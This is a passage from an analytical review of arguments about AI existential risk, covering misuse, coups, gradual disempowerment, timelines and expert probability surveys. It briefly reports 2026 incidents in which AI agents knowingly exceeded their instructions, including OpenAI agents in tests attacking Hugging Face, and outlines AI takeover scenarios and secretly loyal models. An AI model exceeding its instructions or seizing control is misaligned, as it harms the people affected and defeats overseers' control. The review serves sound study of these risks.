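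The incidents bear most directly on Carlsmith's claim about alignment. Companies released models that were useful enough to sell but would still knowingly exceed their instructions in some circumstances. The damage was far below a trillion dollars, and nothing in either investigation suggests that the agents could have kept power once people tried to stop them. Carlsmith expected warning shots like these well before any disaster, and he doubted the trillion-dollar claim partly because people might respond to them properly. How far the incidents should raise or lower his later figures therefore depends partly on what developers and governments do next.

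## Catastrophe without a rebellious AI: misuse, concentrated power and gradual loss of control

Most of the arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), from the research group AI Impacts, would still apply if developers fixed everything that went wrong in the 2026 incidents, so that AI systems did what their operators asked and nothing more. Two of the ten belong to the takeover case. One is that capable agents may pursue bad goals, and the other is that a cleverer "species" may come to dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. Most of the rest concern what people might do with obedient AI systems, or what might happen to people who come to rely on them.

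### Who would intend the deaths

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort scenarios in which AI leads to the killing of all or nearly all humans according to who, if anyone, intended the killing. They write one story for each category.

| Who intends to kill | The story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over almost all work and gain legal rights. Solar panels replace farms because they pay better, and people starve. |
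| States | Rival countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically. Small clashes escalate into a world war that leaders can't stop. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight the governments that try to control them. One company releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in a simulated world until they have solved every problem, then carry it out. |
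| AI systems | Two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, build an economy that doesn't need people, and then harvest humans as raw material. |

A scenario that fits several classes counts only in the first one it matches. A scenario is intentional if someone in it intends to kill some people, so the drone war counts as intentional even though no state wanted to kill everyone.

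The stories give people who ask how AI could kill everybody an answer, but they come without probabilities, and each is so detailed that it is very unlikely to happen as written. Despite its label, the first would be a poor example of what happens when AI remains obedient, because its robots hold office, earn their own money and kill humans who resist. Critch and Tsimerman also classify only killings, so they leave out futures in which people survive but have no power.

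### Dangerous knowledge for anyone who asks

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that the danger of a superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever used it. He thinks people wrongly focus on whether it would escape human control, and dismiss the whole risk if they find that implausible.

He imagines a doomsday cultist asking a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Developers could train the system to refuse, but others could undo that training cheaply. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. Some militaries and open-source groups wouldn't want the system to refuse requests. Developers also can't easily separate safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge,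 since quantum mechanics helped produce both modern medicine and nuclear weapons.

Few people want to end the world, but some have tried. The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, wanted to bring about an apocalypse. According to one historian, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin in the cult's possession to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that a superintelligence would supply the competence that such groups have lacked.

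All this matters only if there is a catastrophic technology to discover. Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis is that some cheap, easily made technology could end humanity or kill most of it. Nielsen thinks the hypothesis is probably true, but admits that he can't prove it, and that an acquaintance he respects, who thinks it extremely unlikely, can't disprove it. He also accepts that his real worry is human ingenuity, which would be dangerous even without AI. But he argues that a superintelligence might quickly find what would otherwise take centuries, and then put it within reach of people with no expertise.

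The best objection Nielsen considers is that institutions will adapt, as they did when governments agreed to protect the ozone layer. He replies that some changes come too suddenly, and gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. But another of his examples supports the objection. Biologists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, which might evade the immune defences of many species, publicly gave up the work once they understood the danger. They could do this because only a few laboratories had the necessary skills, a protection that AI might remove.

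Nielsen's argument is much better evidence for a catastrophe than for extinction. He uses "xrisk" for disasters that kill hundreds of millions as well as those that kill everyone. A virus that killed 99% of people would still leave about 80 million survivors, though he points out that war and failing infrastructure could kill many of them. Grace and Young add that inventing a weapon doesn't make its use likely, and that weapons capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

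The other objection is that this is a job for biosecurity. That is largely right for pandemics, because laboratories that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences whether a person or a machine designed them. Anyone comparing causes, as Ines and Tomas were, can count a pandemic designed with AI under "AI" or "pandemics", but shouldn't count it under both. The case for treating AI separately is stronger if there are many dangerous technologies that nobody has thought of yet, because controlling access to the most capable models might delay all of them, while screening DNA would do nothing about them.

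### Seizing power without followers

People who want to seize a country have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running. One reason coups fail is that any of these people can refuse. AI systems could do much of the fighting, administration and surveillance, so a small group that controlled them would need far fewer people. Alignment doesn't solve this problem if it means following the orders of whoever is in control.

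Grace and Young make a related argument that a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian might agree on policy today, but if one of them gained unlimited power, the others might see the resulting world as a terrible loss. Grace and Young also note that human values might turn out to be fairly similar after enough reflection, and that the argument applies to anything that empowers people, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. The second objection is fair against their argument but weaker against the worry about coups, because most technologies don't replace the people who might refuse to take part.

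A terrible dictatorship isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe, because it can end when the ruler dies, heirs quarrel, subjects revolt or a foreign army invades. To destroy humanity's prospects, a regime would have to control the world, or at least be safe from the rest of it. It would also have to outlast its founders and use its power badly. AI makes a permanent regime easier to imagine, since automated police wouldn't mutiny and could keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions. But each condition makes such a catastrophe less likely, so someone could think that an AI-assisted coup in some country is quite likely and a permanent world dictatorship very unlikely.

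Much of the remedy for concentrated power is political. Competition authorities can try to stop one company from getting far ahead, and legislatures can limit emergency powers. But general reforms would miss some problems that need technical work. If a few executives secretly trained a model to be loyal to them, somebody would have to examine the model to find out. Designing military systems that refuse illegal orders is also partly a technical job. The risk of concentrated power therefore supports some work specific to AI, but it gives a constitutional lawyer little reason to retrain as a machine learning researcher.

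### When things go wrong slowly

A released virus and a coup would both be sudden. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls catastrophes caused by one abrupt, large-scale event "decisive". She contrasts them with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed public trust, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and countries too distrustful to cooperate drift into war. A stronger society might have recovered from the blackout.

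Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic fairly quickly. Her distinction between decisive and accumulative risks is more useful for choosing remedies. She recommends central control of the most advanced AI development for decisive risks and, for accumulative ones, a network of regulators who watch different sectors and share what they find. Much of the work on accumulative risks would go to people who already deal with fraud, privacy or financial stability.

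In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a scenario they called gradual disempowerment, in which institutions may keep working very well but no longer serve human interests. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served those interests tolerably because they needed people. Firms needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that ruined its members tended not to last. If AI can do the work better, competition will push every organisation to replace people. The losses can reinforce one another, since people who lose their income also lose political influence they could have used to protect it.

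Three more of Grace and Young's arguments describe parts of this process. One is that people may hand decisions to AI because it makes better ones, and end up like a child king among far more competent advisers. Grace and Young object that people already use software far superior to themselves without losing control of it, and that AI systems might have to compete for users' trust. The other two arguments are that events may move too fast for anyone to make a considered choice, and that competition may produce a result that none of the competitors wanted.

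Gradual loss of control could begin before AI replaces anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, points out that workers will probably first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing some of it.

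Oil-dependent countries are a partial precedent for an automated economy. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the units of text that AI models process, compares such an economy with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments get most of their income from oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. The paper claims that most people in these states live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia, where citizens are fairly prosperous, but they have little say in government, which fits the theory that governments listen less to people whose work they don't need. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Its history supports the paper's advice to pass such taxes early, while governments still have reasons to care what voters want.

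### Whether people would let it happen

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the most convincing versions of their scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few humans. If people own AI systems that faithfully invest, lobby and argue for them, it is hard to see how everyone would lose out. Defenders answer that ownership depends on the state to enforce it, and that a government's AI systems may serve the government rather than any person in it. They give the example of the British King, who can't spend the taxes that officials still collect in his name. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war, an execution and the overthrow of James II, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of control.

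*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the scenarios of both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher, objects that these scenarios contain feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process. Violent resistance is central to his critique. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters resisted peacefully in 2023 by striking for limits on AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so he thinks it unlikely that they would all slide smoothly into the same permanent powerlessness.

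The point about different countries is strong, because a country that kept people in charge could show others that it was possible. The history of protest is weaker evidence. The loom-breakers had little lasting effect, and a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to change. Jedlička himself predicts serious conflict, so his argument makes a quiet catastrophe seem less likely but doesn't show that the future will be safe.

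*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts gradual disempowerment as existential only if humans lose meaningful influence over civilisation and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. A century of rule by unaccountable bureaucracies would not qualify if people could eventually vote or fight their way out. Even permanent powerlessness might leave people numerous and rich, and whether that is a catastrophe depends on how much self-government matters compared with comfort.

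The objection about remedies is strongest here, because taxes, voting rights and rules on ownership are ordinary politics. The field that 80,000 Hours calls neglected is small, but an enormous number of people work on tax and democracy. A defender can reply that very few of them are planning for a state that doesn't need its citizens. That is probably true, but the case for priority then depends on how much those few could achieve, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

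### Adding the routes together

Grace and Young warn that their arguments often don't describe independent scenarios, so the probabilities assigned to them can't simply be added up. Some of the arguments are that nobody fully understands how AI systems work inside, that very large changes tend to bring large risks, and that many experts are worried. These may be reasons to raise an estimate of the risk, but they don't describe additional ways a catastrophe could happen.

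Real routes to catastrophe overlap too. A group that used AI to seize power would have to trust its AI systems with an army, and might then lose control of them. In an example with invented figures, AI takeover happens in 50 of 1,000 equally likely futures, a small group seizes lasting power in 30, and gradual disempowerment happens in 40. Ten futures include both takeover and seizure, 15 include takeover and gradual disempowerment, 5 include seizure and gradual disempowerment, and none includes all three. By Critch and Tsimerman's rule, each future counts only under the first route it matches.

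| Route | All futures on this route | Futures not already counted |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 50 | 50 |
| Seizure of power by a small group | 30 | 20 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 90 |

The probability of catastrophe is 9%, which is lower than the 12% you get by adding up the probabilities of each route. If the routes were independent, it would be about 11.5%, so most of the difference comes from assuming that they tend to occur in the same futures. That assumption seems reasonable, because safeguards tend to fail together in a careless world.

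Overlap also changes how much prevention achieves. If preventing one catastrophe leaves the others as likely as before, preventing all AI takeovers would save only 25 of the 90 futures, because the other 25 takeover futures would still go wrong in another way. Preventing seizures of power would save 15. Doing both would save 50, more than the separate gains combined. Someone who adds these routes to the takeover argument should therefore raise their estimate of the total risk, but may have to lower their estimate of how much alignment research could achieve alone.

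## How soon powerful AI may arrive, and why the date matters

Carlsmith's probabilities cover the whole period up to 2070, but someone deciding what to do next year needs to know when in that period the danger is likely to come. Their answer depends on their timeline, meaning their probability distribution over when a given level of AI will arrive. If the date is early, the problem is urgent, and each person working on it matters more because fewer people will have worked on it by then, but slow projects won't finish in time. A late date leaves time for foundational work. It also gives governments and companies decades to notice the problem and perhaps deal with it themselves, which is a reason to work on something else first.

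*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes the probability of each arrival date from "leverage", the good that a piece of work would do if powerful AI arrived on that date. Someone can think early arrival unlikely and still plan mainly for it if their work would achieve far more in that case.

### How the date changes a career or a grant

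Suppose Ines, who chose to work on AI, now has to decide whether to start at once or first spend five years on a doctorate. Again with invented figures, she would do one unit of useful safety research a year if she started now, and three units a year after the doctorate. Only work she finishes before transformative AI arrives counts.

| | AI arrives in 3 years | AI arrives in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
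| Start now | 3 units | 15 units |
| Doctorate first | 0 units | 30 units |

If a unit is worth the same whether AI arrives early or late, she should take the doctorate unless she puts the chance of early arrival above 83%, because she has so much to gain if AI comes late. But a unit might be worth five times as much if AI arrives early, when the field is small and the world unprepared. Starting now would then be worth 15 whichever date is right. The doctorate would be worth 18 if she put the chance of early arrival at 40%, and only 12 if she put it at 60%. Moving from 40% to 60% would therefore change which career she should choose, even if she thought AI just as dangerous as before.

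Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most influence over whether AI takes over if AI research becomes fully automated within a few years. Money probably has more influence if full automation comes around 2035, because people need to be trained before they can spend tens of billions of dollars well. A grantmaker who expects full automation in 2027 might pay for detailed safety plans that rely on existing techniques. One who expects it in 2035 or later has more reason to fund outreach to students or a safety research community in China.

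How fast funders should spend is less clear. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The field was then spending at most 3%. The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* never recommends more than 5%, even with an aggressive timeline. Expecting AI sooner is a reason to spend faster, but the modelling assumptions seem to matter about as much as the date.

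### What a panel of experts expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

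- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

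If we treat the experts' medians as one person's view, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%. It passes 50% only in the late 2050s, not in 2050 as it is easy to assume. The chance by 2039 is about 20%, so it would be a mistake to plan on AGI arriving by then or to ignore the possibility.

The survey also repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. It used a ten-point scale on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most forecasts changed by a point or less over those nine months of fast progress, but about 15% of participants raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than that.

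The experts have tended to underestimate AI progress in their short-range forecasts. METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, in hours of skilled human work. When the survey's eighth wave opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before that wave had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts were further off in an earlier wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed.

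These misses are a reason to make the panel's later dates somewhat earlier, but it is hard to say by how much, because the AGI definition covers every desk job and faster progress in software may not carry over to all of them. In a separate survey, Epoch AI and two other groups found that 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, had forecast 2025's benchmark scores fairly well, though they expected leading AI companies to earn about half of what those companies actually earned. Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of results is apparently little evidence of which group has the right timeline.

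### Why one group's dates keep moving

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Its forecasters track a milestone called "Automated Coder", when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model that put full coding automation roughly three to five years later than before. The estimate moved mainly because the group had changed its modelling, not because AI had progressed more slowly than it expected.

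Three months later the dates moved back toward the present. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Evidence played a larger part this time. METR's time horizons were growing faster than the two had assumed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

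Their model is sensitive to assumptions that nobody can yet check. Changing one of its 33 parameters, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project later added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. On these estimates, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If AI made programmers only 4% faster today, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, reaching 19 would take nearly four years. The date therefore depends less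 on today's speed-up, which is hard to measure, than on whether the gain keeps doubling at that rate.

Two other methods gave similar dates, and the group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again. Agreement between methods is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs and acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They now say their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically possible. If governments slowed it down, a later arrival would not show the forecasts were wrong.

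Much apparent disagreement comes from people forecasting different things. Toby Ord, the author of *The Precipice*, gives his own timeline in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
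| LEAP experts | AGI, in the judgement of most of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |

Ord argues that a single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance to dates more than about 25 years away. Ord's own 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. Someone with a range that wide should prepare for several dates rather than a single one such as 2038, and ideally different people would prepare for different dates.

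### The argument for a sudden acceleration

The shortest timelines usually depend on AI systems doing AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1966. A machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reluctantly concludes that full automation of AI research is now coming. Anthropic's own figures are the most detailed evidence for this view.

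According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When researchers asked successive models to make a small training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from about threefold to 52-fold in under a year. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Claude was much weaker at choosing which problems to work on, but Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well.

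Whether this leads to an explosion depends on a race that Bostrom expresses as a fraction:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement

If AI systems do the design work, the effort going into improving them grows as they improve. Growth is then exponential if the difficulty of further improvement stays constant, and faster than exponential if it falls. If difficulty rises as fast as effort, progress is steady, and if it rises faster, progress slows. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

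In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad gives five objections to growth on this scale. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Good ideas become harder to find, and AI researchers would face the same problem because the easy discoveries have already been made. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because companies put vastly more people and money into the work, while research productivity fell eighteenfold. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. Growth also runs into physical limits, such as energy and the time it takes to build factories. Finally, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in chess ratings and weather prediction, so intelligence may grow much more slowly than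 the resources behind it.

Thorstad also warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep. A famous 1960 model of population growth implied that the number of people would become infinite in 2026.

Thorstad makes a strong case against machines becoming thousands of times more intelligent than people within months, but a weaker one against the smaller acceleration that would be enough to cause trouble. If people kept doing 5% of AI research and machines did the rest instantly, research could still go twenty times faster, making ten years of progress in six months. Waiting for experiments to run would probably lower that figure a good deal, but regulators would struggle with even a fivefold speed-up. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that beat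 the best humans at some important tasks.

*Rebooting the singularity* replies similarly, arguing that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying as the strong one and much better supported. In the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad complains that defenders keep retreating to weaker versions when challenged. That is a fair criticism of anyone who used the strong version to raise money, but it doesn't refute the weak one.

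Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon is now the best candidate. By Anthropic's account, it rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. But it is based on software tasks with clear success criteria, and an AI system could become very good at those without becoming equally good at deciding what to research. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord considers self-improvement uniquely dangerous but thinks it might not work at all.

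### AI as a normal technology

Even if AI systems improve quickly, the world may change more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulations change slowly. For example, a model that passes a medical exam still has to earn the trust of hospitals and insurers. The essay's title misleads some readers, since Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species.

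People who see AI as a normal technology share more ground with the forecasters of *AI 2027* than they may appear to. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), people from both camps agreed that AI would mostly behave like a normal tool until strong AGI arrived, if it did. They expected systems to master existing benchmarks by 2028 but to remain too unreliable for high-assurance uses through at least 2029.

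Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their view despite fast progress in 2026, but they have said what might lead them to abandon it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one from recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't worry much about it. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) said they expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and announced a new organisation that would, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected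 the papers that AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

The claim that adoption will be slow is a good reply to predictions that most jobs will vanish within a few years. It also suggests that gradual disempowerment would be slow, because that scenario requires organisations everywhere to replace people. Slow adoption would offer less protection against a takeover that begins inside an AI company. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so the attack did not depend on other organisations adopting them. An AI company can also use a new model for its own research long before most customers have found a use for the previous one.

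### Whether AGI is too far away to matter

Critics have long objected that it is premature to work on controlling AGI when nobody knows how to build it. Ord, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner, notes that before ChatGPT a "long" timeline meant no sign of AGI for at least 30 years, and perhaps not this century. Many people who defend long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. The LEAP experts' median forecast is later than that, so the objection still has a factual basis, but critics can no longer cite a consensus that AGI is remote.

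A stronger objection is that safety work should wait. Researchers in 2045 will know what the dangerous systems look like and will have better tools, so today's work might be wasted, while the same money could prevent deaths from malaria now. Someone confident that AGI would not arrive before 2060 could reasonably put off most safety work. But that confidence isn't justified when there is a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. Ord compares delaying despite such a risk to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year.

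Waiting also rules out work that takes a long time. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which Ord had never heard of. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord once thought there was no time to write another book about existential risk, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so the book would probably be in time. A funder could reasonably wait until a particular model exists to test its safeguards, but the people who would test them need to be trained before then.

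## Estimates of the probability, and whether they can be trusted

The mayor in Ord's volcano example knows the chance of an eruption, but published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from under 0.1% to 95%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from asking different people about different outcomes over different periods.

### Who gave which number

The largest survey behind these figures is now three years old. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Each researcher answered one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when Katja Grace answered critics of the method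 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear, climate or biological risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The tournament defined "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later exercise with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

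Three sets of figures date from 2026. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) reports the answers of 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in the field. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes the forecasting site Metaculus. The ninth wave of the LEAP expert panel, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives separate forecasts for a 2030 in which progress has been slow and AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and one in which progress has been rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

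| Who answered | When | What AI causes | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% (mean 16%) |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | The same, because humans can't control AI | No limit | 10% (mean 19%) |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% (mean 14%) |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
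| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | About 3% (a mean) |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |

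The LEAP question includes a disaster that leaves seven billion people alive and able to rebuild, but not a takeover that kills hardly anyone. The reverse is true of the safety leaders' question, and the leaders interpreted it differently from one another. One put extinction below 10% and saw more danger in disempowerment, while another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

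Both Astral Codex Ten and *The Economics of p(doom)* wrongly quote Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction by 2100. His estimate is for existential catastrophe of any kind over roughly the next century, which includes outcomes other than extinction, and about ten percentage points of it come from AI. Comparing it with the tournament's extinction forecasts makes the gap look larger than it is.

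"Catastrophe" can also mean something far smaller. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, but those results could include a financial loss of $100 billion. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The LEAP experts gave a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050, even with rapid progress.

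### What the two LEAP scenarios add

The experts' estimate is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both wrote that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Rapid progress also raised concerns about concentrated power, with the median expert giving roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

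Slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk to a fifth. Panellists may have considered that states might also be more hostile, or companies more reckless, in a world where AI advances quickly.

Anyone who wants a single number from the panel has to decide how likely each scenario is. When LEAP began in 2025, its slow scenario for 2030 had AI completing about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. METR's time horizon had reached 12 hours by March 2026. Slow progress in robotics or scientific research is still possible, but the slow scenario looks out of date for software, which is a reason to lean towards the higher figures.

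### The check on the 2022 forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. On the AI questions, both groups had thought the actual results unlikely, and the superforecasters were further off.

| AI result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
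|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Accuracy so far gives little reason to trust the AI experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Domain experts did worse on climate technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any long-run risk. Individual forecasters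 were also no more accurate than two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend.

One reason for the missing correlation is that participants agreed much more about AI's near future than about its dangers, as *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* records. If an optimist and a pessimist make nearly the same forecast for 2025, the outcome can't show which of them is right about 2100.

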